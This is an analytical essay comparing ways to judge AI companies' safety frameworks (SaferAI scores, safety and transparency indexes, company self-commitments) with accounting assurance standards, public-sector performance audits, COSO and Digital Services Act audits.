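Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI scores much above 50%, but a company with Anthropic's risk officer and audits and OpenAI's committee would score 80%. SaferAI combined the best practices of all twelve companies in the same way across all 65 criteria. This hypothetical company would score 47%, 39%, 54% and 75% on the four groups of criteria. The average is 54%, three times the median company's score.

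The good provisions are widely scattered among companies. A company that copied the best version of each group of provisions, taking identification and analysis from OpenAI and treatment and governance from Anthropic, would score only about 38%. It would have to choose the best version of each individual clause to reach 54%.

The peer ceiling combines an outside criterion with a norm reconstructed from commitments. SaferAI chose the criteria and their weights, but the level comes from what competitors have already promised. If the risk officer counted double in the example, Anthropic would rise to 59%, OpenAI would fall to 35% and the ceiling would fall to 79%, without any change in the companies' commitments.

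The ceiling is therefore good evidence against the claim that stronger commitments are impossible, particularly for governance. Risk committees and internal auditors are old ideas, and the gap in governance between the median of 20% and the ceiling of 75% suggests that most AI companies have not adopted them. In risk analysis, even the ceiling is 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well.

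But a competitor's promise is weaker evidence of feasibility than its practice. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score belongs to a company outside the five that SaferAI counts as the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). A company with less capable models may find it easy to promise a demanding safeguard that it doesn't expect to need soon. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. G42 has the highest scores for its risk committee and its external audits, so the peer standard on those points may partly reflect SaferAI's own advice. And because the ceiling takes the highest of twelve scores on each criterion, it tends to include scores that were too generous.

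### Grades and indexes

SaferAI built on an earlier proposal, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung's *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), published when only four companies had released a framework. The rubric has seven criteria and 21 indicators, which cover whether a framework would work if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders can check. Graders mark each criterion from A to F. The graders could be researchers answering a survey, experts who revise their grades after a workshop, or auditors with access to confidential information.

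Alaga and colleagues did not grade any companies, and they acknowledged that their rubric has weaknesses. It has no sample commitments for companies to copy, many of its criteria are hard to measure, and all of them count equally although they are probably not equally important. SaferAI's long checklists and weights address much of this. Unlike the peer ceiling, the top mark in both rubrics doesn't depend on what the industry already does. Alaga and colleagues allow that the ideal framework might forbid training any frontier model until someone can formally verify that it is safe, in which case a company could match the best of its competitors on everything and still get an F.

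Outside groups now regularly use letter grades to judge AI companies. For the fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, collected public evidence up to 3 June and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Reviewers graded only the domains they knew about. The Institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domains.

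| Company | Overall | Score (A = 4.0) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

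The reviewers had no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so two of them could agree on every fact and still give different grades. This lets a reviewer give more weight to a very serious failing than a formula would, but it makes the grade hard to check. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C reflects seven reviewers who agreed or a split between As and Fs.

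For the safety frameworks column, the Institute used SaferAI's indicators and much of its evidence, and its own panel did only the grading. The column is therefore not independent evidence for SaferAI's ranking. The five companies that appear in both are in the same order, except that the panel put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta. The Institute also reports that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the scores above apply to the earlier frameworks, including the version of Anthropic's policy that still had the promise to pause.

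*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build a model, what the model is like, and how people use it. Wan and colleagues invited companies to report on their own practices and gathered the information themselves for six that did not. The average score was about 40 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little incentive to earn an excellent one.

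A high score on this index doesn't mean that a company is safe. For example, a company earns a point for disclosing its risk thresholds, whether or not they are sensible. An outside criterion can therefore leave the question of whether a company's precautions are adequate just as open as the company's own promise does.

Raters revise their criteria too, which makes trends hard to interpret. The average transparency score was 58 in 2024, and *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31. But Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the index's own web page, explains that the new edition added indicators and made several others stricter, so some of the fall must come from the change in criteria. Particular disclosures give the clearest evidence of a real decline. For example,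 in 2024 AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy used for training, but in 2025 it did not. The *AI Safety Index* has the same problem on a smaller scale. OpenAI slipped from C+ to C after the previous edition, but the Institute had also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use.

### Why OpenAI scores both 83% and 33%

OpenAI and Anthropic lead on both the White House commitments and SaferAI's criteria, but with very different scores.

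| | White House commitments | SaferAI's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% (1st of 16) | 33% (2nd of 12) |
| Anthropic | 80% (2nd of 16) | 34% (1st of 12) |
| Typical company | 53% (mean) | 18% (median) |

Relative to the other companies, OpenAI does at least as well on SaferAI's criteria as on the White House commitments, scoring nearly twice as much as the typical company. Its score of 33% looks poor only if read as an exam mark. The order of the top two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, means little in either column. A single indicator separates them on the White House commitments, and Anthropic leads on SaferAI's criteria only because of governance. OpenAI would come first there if governance made up less than about 19% of the total, rather than the current 25%.

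Part of the gap comes from how points were awarded. On the White House commitments, a company got full credit for clearing a minimum standard, while SaferAI gave partial credit for partial measures. SaferAI's discussion gives OpenAI's score, or implies that it is zero, for 16 of its 20 governance criteria. Those scores average 43%. If every score above zero counted as a pass, OpenAI would pass 11 of the 16, or 69%, on the same evidence.

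The assessments also used different evidence. For the White House scores, Wang and colleagues counted research papers and blog posts. SaferAI read only the frameworks, reasoning that a paper may describe a one-off experiment, while a framework commits a company to continuing a practice. Anthropic had described open-ended red-teaming, a search for harms that nobody has thought of yet, in research from 2022. It got almost no credit for this practice because its framework didn't include it.

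The choice of criteria probably matters most. Companies had been willing to sign the White House commitments, whereas SaferAI deliberately chose an ideal that no AI company yet meets. The transparency index is a useful check because it shares two authors with the White House study, inspired that study's method, and also rewards public disclosure. Yet OpenAI scored 83% on the White House commitments and was in the group that averaged 36 on the transparency index. The index covers a later year, but it also has many indicators on subjects that OpenAI never promised to disclose, such as the sources of its training data and the water used in training. So even similar researchers using similar methods can reach very different scores when their criteria differ.

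### The case for using a company's own words

A company that publishes a commitment knows the standard before it acts, so it can't object that the rule was invented afterwards. It has also accepted the standard, so the reviewer doesn't have to defend a right to impose one. Because its staff know its systems, they can write a threshold that fits the tests they run, or leave out a safeguard that makes no sense for their product. Wang and colleagues found that a text shared by many companies can fit badly. The White House, for example, asked for strong protection of model weights even from companies that mostly don't develop models.

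These are good reasons to take a company's promises seriously, but a reviewer who relies only on those promises will reward vagueness. Suppose one developer promises outside testing before every release and manages it for nine releases out of ten, while another says it "may" arrange outside tests and never does. Only the first is in breach, even though it is the more careful company. A reviewer also can't find a company in breach of a framework it never published.

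Companies can also move from the first position to the second. SaferAI found that xAI committed in the February 2025 draft of its framework to having outside teams test its safeguards. In the August version, xAI said only that it "may" give vetted outside teams unredacted versions of its publications. xAI also removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. Its Grok 4 model, released between the two versions, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests. A reviewer who reads only the August version has no thresholds to compare those results with.

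The best reply is that a reviewer should report the strength of the promises alongside the rate of compliance. For example, a reviewer could fairly say that a company kept all four of its commitments but that none of them limits what it can release. A reviewer can also count silence against a company, as Wang and colleagues did. Both remedies work, but they depend on a view of what the company should have promised, which is an outside criterion. The argument from notice and consent therefore supports using a company's words to decide whether it broke a promise, but it doesn't show that they should be the only standard.

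Judging companies by their own words also makes them difficult to compare. If one company keeps 18 of 20 promises and another keeps four of four, nobody can say which is safer without comparing the promises. Joint commitments, such as those made to the White House or at Seoul, partly solve this because every signatory accepts the same text. However, they have the poor fit that Wang and colleagues describe, and negotiators may have to settle for wording that the most reluctant company will accept.

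A subtler problem arises when companies define their limits by reference to one another. In the versions SaferAI scored, Google DeepMind, when deciding whether to release a model, could consider how much the model added to the risk from competitors' models. Meta's threshold applied only to a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, though it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to act.

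Each clause can be reasonable for one company and still allow standards to fall across the industry. If every developer promises that its next model will be at most 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous one on the market, then from a starting risk of 100, the first developer could release a model at 110, the next at 121, and the third at 133. After eight such releases the risk would have more than doubled, though a compliance reviewer would have passed every one.

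The Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, replies that a fixed limit may put a careful company at a disadvantage while its rivals use weaker safeguards. The company's restraint may then do it serious harm and protect hardly anyone. This is a serious argument about what one company should do in a race, but it doesn't make the result of the race acceptable. A reviewer who wants to know how much risk the public faces needs a fixed baseline, and companies can provide one themselves. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons refers to the tools available in 2021, which will stay the same whatever its competitors release.

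Some outside criteria, including the peer ceiling, have the same weakness. In the example with three governance criteria, if Anthropic abolished its risk officer, the ceiling would fall from 80% to 55%. OpenAI would then be much closer to the ceiling without having improved.

### The case for outside criteria, and against

With a common set of criteria, a reviewer can compare companies that have promised different things and notice what all of them have left out. For example, none of the twelve companies had promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, so all of them scored zero on that criterion. A reviewer who checked only whether the companies complied with their own frameworks would have missed this omission.

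Stable criteria also show when a company weakens its commitments. While SaferAI was preparing its ratings, Google DeepMind published a new version of its framework that replaced the names of three internal oversight councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". The company's score for oversight fell. Judged only by the new text, it would have been easier to find compliant, because almost any committee could count as appropriate.

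The main objection to outside criteria is that raters choose ones that reflect their own values. The *AI Safety Index* includes an indicator for whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Another indicator is whether the company answered the Future of Life Institute's own survey. Someone can think that AI is dangerous and still oppose the ban, and a company might run excellent tests and ignore the survey. The reviewers also considered military work, which people disagree about for reasons that have little to do with whether the technology works as intended.

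Raters can't avoid such choices, but they can disclose them. SaferAI publishes its weights and scores, so a critic who cares less about governance can recalculate the ranking, as in the comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic above. The Institute's reviewers each weighed the indicators privately, which makes it much harder for a reader who disagrees about superintelligence to remove that indicator and recalculate the grades.

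Outside criteria may also fit AI developers badly. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power developed their methods over decades, partly by learning from accidents, and can estimate how often a part will fail. AI companies have no comparable record for a model that helps someone build a weapon. A developer could raise its SaferAI score by announcing that it accepts a 1% annual chance of a certain amount of damage, even if it had no way to tell whether the true chance was 0.1% or 10%.

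SaferAI's partial answer is that a stated tolerance lets outsiders hold the company to it and makes it obvious if the company later raises the limit. That seems like a good reason to write the number down, but it is less convincing as evidence that a company with a number is safer today. SaferAI doesn't claim to have shown that higher scores mean less risk. Low scores in risk analysis may partly reflect how immature the science is. A company has less excuse for lacking a risk committee, since setting one up needs no scientific breakthrough.

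The complaint that companies had no notice of the criteria weakens with time. A company could fairly say that it had not seen SaferAI's criteria when it wrote its first framework, but any company revising its framework now can read all 65. Similarly, 35 of the 37 indicators in the latest *AI Safety Index* had appeared in the previous edition. The companies still haven't consented to these criteria, but it isn't clear why a finding that a practice is unsafe should require their consent. A bridge inspector doesn't need the builder to agree on how much weight a bridge should carry. Consent matters much more for a finding that a company broke its word.

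### Matching the criterion to the question

An employee who joined a company because of its safety policy, or a customer who relied on that policy, mostly wants to know whether the company did what it said. The company's own words are the right criterion for that, and a low score from SaferAI would be irrelevant. An insurer choosing between two developers needs to apply the same criteria to both. It should prefer a rating with published weights, because it can then drop the parts that don't affect its losses.

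A legislator can use the peer ceiling to judge whether it would be realistic to require more. A researcher who needs data about a model will find the transparency index more useful than any of the safety grades. Neither is much help to someone who lives near a data centre or a virology laboratory and wants to know whether the risk is acceptable. That person needs a limit that doesn't depend on what any company has promised or what its competitors do, and a way to measure whether a company is within it. Outside criteria can in principle supply both, but the low ceiling for risk analysis suggests that the means of measurement is still largely missing.

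## How accountants and public auditors choose criteria

Accountants' professional standards make good criteria a condition of starting work, so an accountant is supposed to turn down a job when nobody has a usable way to measure the subject. Someone who rates AI companies can instead score a vague commitment and add a caveat. State auditors often examine programmes that no ready standard covers, so they have had to learn to build criteria from laws, policies and expert advice.

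### The rule on accepting an engagement

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the main international standard for checking claims about most subjects other than a company's past finances. Accountants use it to check, for example, compliance with a law or value for money. It was issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose rules accountants in many countries follow. Sustainability reports now have their own standard, but ISAE 3000 still applies to other subjects, according to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025). These would include an AI company's safety commitments.

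Before accepting an engagement, the accountant must establish that the criteria are suitable and that the people who will rely on the report can see them. If either condition fails and the client can't fix it, the accountant must decline unless the law requires the engagement, in which case the report may not claim to follow the standard. An accountant who discovers during the work that the criteria are unsuitable must consider withdrawing. If they continue, they must give a qualified or adverse verdict, or decline to give one.

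In the United States, *AT Section 101* sets the same condition. This standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies, requires accountants to refuse work if the criteria are so subjective or vague that competent people could not ordinarily get similar results. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) based its own standards for this kind of work on ISAE 3000, according to the Journal of Accountancy (2016).

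A client can't avoid the rule by asking for a lighter review. Accountants offer two levels of assurance. With reasonable assurance, they give an opinion, for instance that the company complied with a law. With limited assurance, they do less work and report only whether they found anything to suggest that it didn't. Checking fewer documents doesn't make a promise any clearer, so both boards treat criteria that are unsuitable at one level as unsuitable at the other.

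However, the accountant may narrow the subject. If a safety policy has ten clauses and suitable criteria exist for only three, the accountant can report on those three and state that the report doesn't cover the rest.

### Five characteristics of suitable criteria

Suppose a hospital says its emergency department treats patients quickly, and hires an accountant to check. ISAE 3000 requires the criterion for "quickly" to have five characteristics.

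| Characteristic | What it requires | A criterion that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The result helps the report's users to make decisions | Time until a receptionist greets the patient |
| Completeness | The result omits nothing that could reasonably affect those decisions | Average wait for a doctor, ignoring patients who gave up and went home |
| Reliability | Different auditors would get reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances | "Doctors see patients promptly" |
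| Neutrality | The result is free from bias | Average wait during a week that the hospital picks |
| Understandability | The users can understand the result | A "flow index" that combines 14 measures with unexplained weights |

The PCAOB's list has only four items. It calls reliability "measurability" and neutrality "objectivity", and leaves out understandability.

The scorers of the White House commitments disagreed on almost a quarter of their first scores, which suggests that some of their indicators were not yet reliable enough. The IAASB also rules out "vague descriptions of expectations" as criteria, which would exclude many sentences in safety frameworks.

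Several criteria can have all five characteristics and still give different answers. The IAASB's example is customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by the number of complaints it resolved to the customer's satisfaction, and another by the number of repeat purchases within three months. Both can be suitable, but repeat purchases would be a poor measure for the only electricity supplier in a town, because its customers have to keep buying from it even if they are unhappy. The accountant has to judge which characteristics matter most in a given engagement.

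### Criteria that readers can see

Users need to see the criteria to understand how the accountant reached the verdict. The company can publish them, or the accountant can print them in the report. Some criteria, such as measuring time in hours and minutes, need no publication because everybody knows them.

Under this rule, if OpenAI hired an accountant to confirm that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed its alignment tests, the accountant could not issue a report to the general public while the pass mark stayed secret. The accountant could still issue the report to people who had seen the pass mark, such as the company's board or a regulator. The PCAOB requires accountants to restrict a report in this way if only certain people have access to the criteria. So an accountant can audit against a confidential internal standard, but the public can't rely on the audit. Anyone can read a reconstructed norm,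 but it may differ from the rule that staff applied.

### Established criteria and criteria made for one engagement

The IAASB presumes that criteria are suitable if a law prescribes them, or if a recognised expert body issued them after a transparent process and they meet the users' needs. It calls these "established criteria". Accountants have to examine all other criteria more closely, including those that a company or an industry association wrote for itself.

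A safety framework belongs with the others because the company writes it and can change it on its own. California requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so one could argue that the law now prescribes the criteria. But the presumption holds only if there is no evidence against it, and a clause that depends on what the company considers acceptable is fairly strong evidence against it.

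Reconstructed norms are also not established criteria, because a reviewer develops them for a particular review. The IAASB allows such criteria unless they would mislead the report's users. It prefers that the users or the client acknowledge beforehand that the criteria suit their purposes. If the criteria serve a specific purpose, the accountant must warn readers that the results may not suit other purposes. The IAASB also suggests that the accountant disclose where the criteria came from, why they are suitable if they are not established, and any significant interpretations of them.

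For Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new model in research, such a disclosure might read: "We took this criterion from the company's November 2026 announcement. No law or standards body has adopted it. We counted the 14 days from the end of the final training stage. Our finding does not show that the model was safe to use after the 14 days." A reader who thinks training ends earlier can see where they disagree.

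Accountants have audited voluntary industry commitments before. In 1986, after scandals over military purchasing and an inquiry by a presidential commission, 32 American defence contractors signed up to six principles of business ethics. Each year they answered a questionnaire on matters such as whether they had a written code of conduct, and they could hire an accountant to check their answers. The PCAOB's *AT Section 9101* deals with whether the criteria for such a check are suitable and available.

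The questions were narrow enough for an accountant to answer, but this also limited what a good result meant. The accountant checked whether the company had policies matching its answers and had put them into operation. The report gave no assurance that employees obeyed the code or that the company followed procurement law. A contractor could therefore get a clean report even if its staff were overcharging the Pentagon.

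### How state auditors build criteria

In the engagements described so far, the company or client usually selects the criteria, and the accountant decides whether they are suitable. State auditors more often select the criteria themselves. In a performance audit, they assess whether a government programme is economical, efficient and effective, and the law rarely specifies how to judge that.

The international standard for this work is ISSAI 3000, from the International Organization of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI), to which most national audit offices belong. In GUID 3920, its guide to the audit process, INTOSAI (2025) explains that the standard builds on the broader principles in ISSAI 100 and ISSAI 300. Under ISSAI 300, a criterion can describe what should happen according to laws or objectives, what people would expect based on sound principles, science and best practice, or what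 could happen under better conditions. The last of these comes close to an outside criterion.

American auditors of public money follow GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), usually called the Yellow Book. The current edition applies to performance audits that began on or after 15 December 2025. Its examples of criteria include laws, an agency's own goals and policies, technical standards, past performance and expert opinions. Because expert opinions are on this list, reconstructing norms from expert statements is less unusual than it might seem to an accountant.

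INTOSAI and GAO mostly give examples of sources of criteria rather than ranking them. *4043 Audit Criteria*, a chapter of the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's audit manual, gives the clearest ranking. It orders sources by how much work auditors must do to justify using them.

| Source | What the auditors must do first |
|---|---|
| Laws, regulations, and policies of the audited body or central government | Check that they relate directly to the audit's objective |
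| Directives, guidelines, plans and tools | Show through research and consultation that they are suitable |
| Criteria that the auditors build from best practice, comparable organisations or their own analysis of a task | The same, with the most effort of the three |

Past use doesn't make a criterion authoritative, so the auditors have to justify it again each time.

For an adequacy review, an AI company's safety framework belongs in the second row at best, and expert recommendations belong in the third. The framework would be in the top row if the company were a Canadian government department, but the Canadian office trusts departmental policies because they carry authority and come out of consultation within government. An AI company can choose whom to consult, or consult nobody.

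Like the scorers of the White House commitments, Canadian auditors split compound criteria into parts that each get a yes or a no. For example, they would assess whether three departments regularly measured the quality of their service separately from whether the departments reported the results to Parliament and the public. A department that measured quality but did not report the results would then meet the first expectation and fail the second.

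### Discussing criteria with the audited body

ISSAI 3000 requires auditors to discuss their criteria with the body they are auditing. Canada's federal audit office also asks the head of the department to acknowledge in writing that the criteria are suitable. The department can tell the auditors if they have misread a law or expect something it has no power to do. Once its head has accepted the criteria, the department will also find it awkward to reject them when the results are bad.

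The discussion also gives the department a chance to talk the auditors into an easier standard. In GUID 3910, its guidance on the central concepts of performance auditing, INTOSAI (2025) says that auditors' independence is important when they identify criteria and discuss them with the audited body. Canadian auditors can use a criterion over the department's objection if they still consider it suitable, but they have to disclose the disagreement in the report and explain their choice.

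A reviewer of AI companies could copy most of this with little effort by sending each company the draft criteria before any scoring begins, then publishing the replies. A company that doesn't reply hasn't agreed to the criteria, but it has had a chance to correct mistakes.

If Canadian auditors find during their work that they don't need a criterion, they record the reason in their files, tell the department and leave the criterion out of the report. Readers may accept this from a state office that has professional standards and a record of its reasons. If an independent critic did the same, readers couldn't tell whether the critic dropped a criterion because it was unnecessary or because the company would have passed it, so the critic should publish the discarded criteria too.

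### An audit of Canada's immigration programme

In 2009 the Auditor General of Canada published an audit of how the country selected foreign workers. The Auditor General's office uses the audit in its manual to show how auditors can build a criterion from several sources: two acts of Parliament, a government-wide management framework and some planning documents.

One objective of the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act is to support the government's immigration goals through "consistent standards and prompt processing". The Federal Accountability Act makes each department's senior official answerable to parliamentary committees for how the department organises its resources. In its management framework, the Treasury Board, the committee of ministers that oversees government administration, describes what it expects of a well-run department. The planning documents show what the government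 intended to do. None of these sources would have been enough alone, because the immigration act doesn't define "prompt" and the management framework isn't about immigration.

The auditors reported that in December 2008 more than 620,000 people were waiting for a decision on applications under the main programme for skilled workers, and had waited for an average of 63 months. "Prompt" is a poor criterion by the IAASB's standards, since two auditors could easily disagree about whether a wait of nine months is prompt, though they would hardly disagree about five years. A vague commitment can therefore support a finding in an extreme case, provided that the reviewer doesn't use it to rank organisations that fall between the extremes.

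The auditors also found that the immigration department had made important decisions about its programmes without properly assessing the costs, benefits and risks. This finding depends much more on the management framework, because it is about how the department made its decisions and would be valid even if they had turned out well. Because the government had written the standard itself, it would have had trouble dismissing it as an outsider's opinion.

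In follow-up audits, Canadian auditors may use their earlier recommendations as criteria, along with any commitments the department made in response. A criterion that auditors once had to assemble from several documents can then be replaced by the department's explicit commitment. Someone who reviews AI companies could do something similar by publishing recommendations, asking for written answers and checking a year later what the companies did.

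### From the Treadway Commission to Sarbanes-Oxley

Expert advice occasionally becomes an established criterion. The best-known example in accounting began in the 1980s, when five American associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives sponsored a commission on fraudulent financial reporting, chaired by James Treadway. In 1987 the Treadway Commission recommended that the managers of listed companies report on the effectiveness of their internal controls, the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts.

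An auditor could not have used this recommendation as a criterion, because accountants and managers did not agree on what effective control was. The commission recognised the problem and asked its sponsors to develop common guidance. They formed the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations (COSO) and had the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand write the text. COSO released a draft for public comment in 1991 and published *Internal Control – Integrated Framework* in 1992.

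COSO divided internal control into five components:

- the control environment, which includes the integrity of managers and the oversight of the board;
- risk assessment;
- control activities, such as requiring two signatures on a large payment;
- information and communication;
- monitoring of whether the controls still work.

For the next ten years, most companies could ignore COSO's criteria. In 1991 Congress had required large banks to report on their internal controls, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, never adopted the general requirement it proposed in 1988. Under *AT Section 501*, a standard in the PCAOB's archive, accountants could examine a company's internal control if its managers had evaluated it using suitable criteria, such as COSO's.

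After Enron and WorldCom collapsed in accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. It requires managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, and auditors of larger companies to report on those controls. The act doesn't mention COSO, but in its 2003 rule the SEC told managers to use "a suitable, recognized control framework" from a body that had followed due process, including public comment, and confirmed that COSO's framework qualified. The SEC looked for a framework that was unbiased, complete and relevant and that allowed consistent measurement, the same four attributes as in PCAOB AT Section 101.

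The professions helped draft the framework, which probably made it usable, because they knew what an auditor could check. Their involvement also created a conflict of interest, since finance executives helped write the standard for their own departments and accounting firms stood to earn fees from applying it. Outside criticism partly corrected this. GAO objected that companies could report on their controls too narrowly, and in 1994 COSO added material on safeguarding assets. Public consultation was also legally necessary, because the framework would not have met the SEC's test without it.

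Legal recognition did the most to spread the framework. Five professional bodies had backed management reports since 1987, but in 2001 most listed companies still didn't have to produce one. Legal recognition could come quickly, though, because a criterion had already been in use for ten years. Under the EU's Digital Services Act and the White House Accord of 2026, by contrast, the audits came before anyone had settled the criteria.

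We can't tell from a single case which of these conditions was necessary. The success also had limits. The framework was nine years old when Enron failed, and its acceptance didn't ensure that auditors applied it properly. When PCAOB inspectors examined 309 audits in 2010, they found that in 46 of them (15%) the auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinion on internal control.

AI development is roughly where American accounting was in 1987. Experts and commissions have made many recommendations, but nobody has turned them into a framework that the profession, the public and the law all recognise. SaferAI's 65 criteria are detailed enough to serve as a draft framework, although a single nonprofit wrote them.

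The slow pace of standard-setting is a serious obstacle. The AICPA published drafts of its latest changes to the American standards in February and March 2026, and if it adopts them they will take effect in June 2029, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026). Developers replace their best models within months. A technical threshold that took three years to agree would apply to systems that hardly anyone still used, but a rule about who can stop a release would stay relevant much longer. A body that wanted to repeat COSO's success would do well to start with such rules.

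### Testing Anthropic's promise to delay

Anthropic's current promise to delay development as needed applies only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model, and only while it believes it has a significant lead.

This is relevant because a regulator or a prospective employee would want to know whether Anthropic will slow down when it can. It is also understandable, though barely, because a careful reader can work out what the company promises and when the promise no longer applies.

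A criterion that depends on whether a developer has a significant lead isn't reliable, because reviewers could apply it differently to the same facts. Suppose Anthropic finishes a powerful new model and its closest competitor seems to be five months behind. One reviewer might call that a significant lead, while another might say the competitor will have such a model soon. They could also disagree about how long a delay the risk required.

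The promise is also not neutral as a criterion, because whether it binds Anthropic depends on the company's own belief about its lead, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to believe that its competitors are close. The company may well judge its lead honestly, but an accountant could not treat the result as free from bias.

Whether the promise is complete depends on who is asking. An employee who wants to know if Anthropic kept its word needs only the terms of the promise. Someone who wants to know if the public is safe needs to know what happens in a close race, when the promise requires nothing. A verdict of "complied" would leave out the most important case for that reader.

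The promise therefore passes two of the five tests for a reader concerned with safety, and three for a reader concerned only with whether Anthropic keeps its word. Either way, an accountant who followed ISAE 3000 would have to decline to audit it as it stands. Anthropic could fix much of the problem by defining a significant lead in months and letting an outside panel estimate the lead.

Without Anthropic's help, a reviewer could assess a narrower part of the same framework, the commitment to publish a risk report every three to six months. Anyone can count the months between two reports, and Anthropic's opinion of its competitors doesn't affect the count. The reviewer would have to tell readers that the verdict covered only the timing of the reports, not the promise to delay.

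## Audits required before their criteria were settled

The Digital Services Act (DSA) makes the largest online platforms in the EU hire an independent auditor every year, although nobody had agreed on what some of its duties required when the first audits began. An accountant can turn down a job that lacks suitable criteria, but the platforms must still be audited. In December 2026, six American technology companies accepted a similar arrangement for AI, agreeing to hire outside auditors a month before their minimum safety standards were due.

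### Criteria under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for their own audits, as Google explains in its *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025). Auditors must reach "a reasonable level of assurance" about compliance, according to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024). Article 37(4) of the act, which *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) reproduces, allows three verdicts: "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative". For either of the last two, the auditor must recommend ways to comply.

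Some of the obligations are easy to check. For example, platforms must keep the documents supporting their risk assessments for at least three years. Others depend on words such as "timely" and "frequently", and the broadest require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks" to fundamental rights, civic discourse and public health.

The European Commission, which supervises these platforms, set rules for the audits in Delegated Regulation 2024/436. When it presented the rules, it said it wanted the reports to offer "a comparative basis for public scrutiny". But it didn't issue the rules until 20 October 2023, more than seven weeks into the period that Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024) covers.

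*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) explains that the regulation leaves auditors to set the criteria for each obligation and requires them to state those criteria in the report. Auditors must base the criteria on information from the platform, including the "benchmarks used by the audited provider". Holznagel thinks this requirement can only concern compatible ways of measuring, though a platform might take it as permission to set its own pass mark. On Holznagel's reading, if a platform records its response times in hours, the auditor should also use hours but decide independently how many are too many.

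The accounting firm EY, which audited Facebook and four other social media platforms, mostly left such decisions to its clients. In the Facebook report, it copied the text of each article as the criterion and, where Facebook's owner Meta had defined a vague word, added "Management's definition". EY had agreed in its contract with Meta not to give opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel found no place in the report where EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

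The Digital Services Act requires platforms to act against users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook set its threshold at seven infringements in a year, after which it blocked the user's content regionally for 24 hours. Its auditor, EY, should have challenged that threshold, because someone could post illegal material six times a year without reaching it. EY also raised no objection to how Facebook let users turn off recommendations based on profiling, although campaigners had complained that the setting did not last. Holznagel suspects EY missed this problem because it had never worked out that the act requires an effective choice.

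EY had reasons for caution, since it is not a court and the Commission might later contradict any threshold it invented. But FTI Consulting, which audited X, went further. The act requires terms and conditions in "clear, plain, intelligible" language, so FTI ran readability tests on X's terms and disclosed the benchmark. X could dispute the choice of test, but anyone could repeat it. Holznagel accepts that audits would become more subjective if every firm interpreted the law this way, but considers that an advantage because disagreement among auditors could help people work out what the law should mean.

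### Labelling paid posts on Facebook

Article 26(2) of the act covers posts published for commercial reasons, such as a video that a face cream's maker paid an influencer to make about the product. Platforms must give users a way to declare such posts and ensure that other users can identify them "in a clear and unambiguous manner". The act doesn't specify how prominent a label has to be, or whether the declaration tool has to work both in the app and on the website. Annabell's *DSA Audits* traces how auditors applied this article in eight of the first reports.

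Facebook's tool is a "Paid Partnership" tag. EY reviewed Meta's own definitions of when users should disclose a commercial relationship, and inspected places on Facebook where users could add the tag. It also sampled commercial posts and confirmed that they carried the tag. EY did not report how many posts it sampled, how it chose them or which places it inspected.

EY concluded that Facebook complied, with comments. Every place EY inspected offered the tag, but there was "no benchmark of placements and surfaces", meaning Facebook had no complete list of the places where commercial posts could appear. Passing checks at 20 places, for example, would be reassuring if Facebook had 22 in total, but much less so if it had 200. EY recommended that Facebook create a list and review it periodically, and Facebook promised to have one by the end of 2024.

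The recommendation was sensible and should have made the next audit easier, but it did not settle what "clear and unambiguous" means. EY also took Meta's definition of a commercial relationship as given, although Annabell's research had found that Meta's policy does not cover every situation in which EU consumer law requires disclosure. EY could have compared the policy with that law, a public criterion that already existed outside the DSA.

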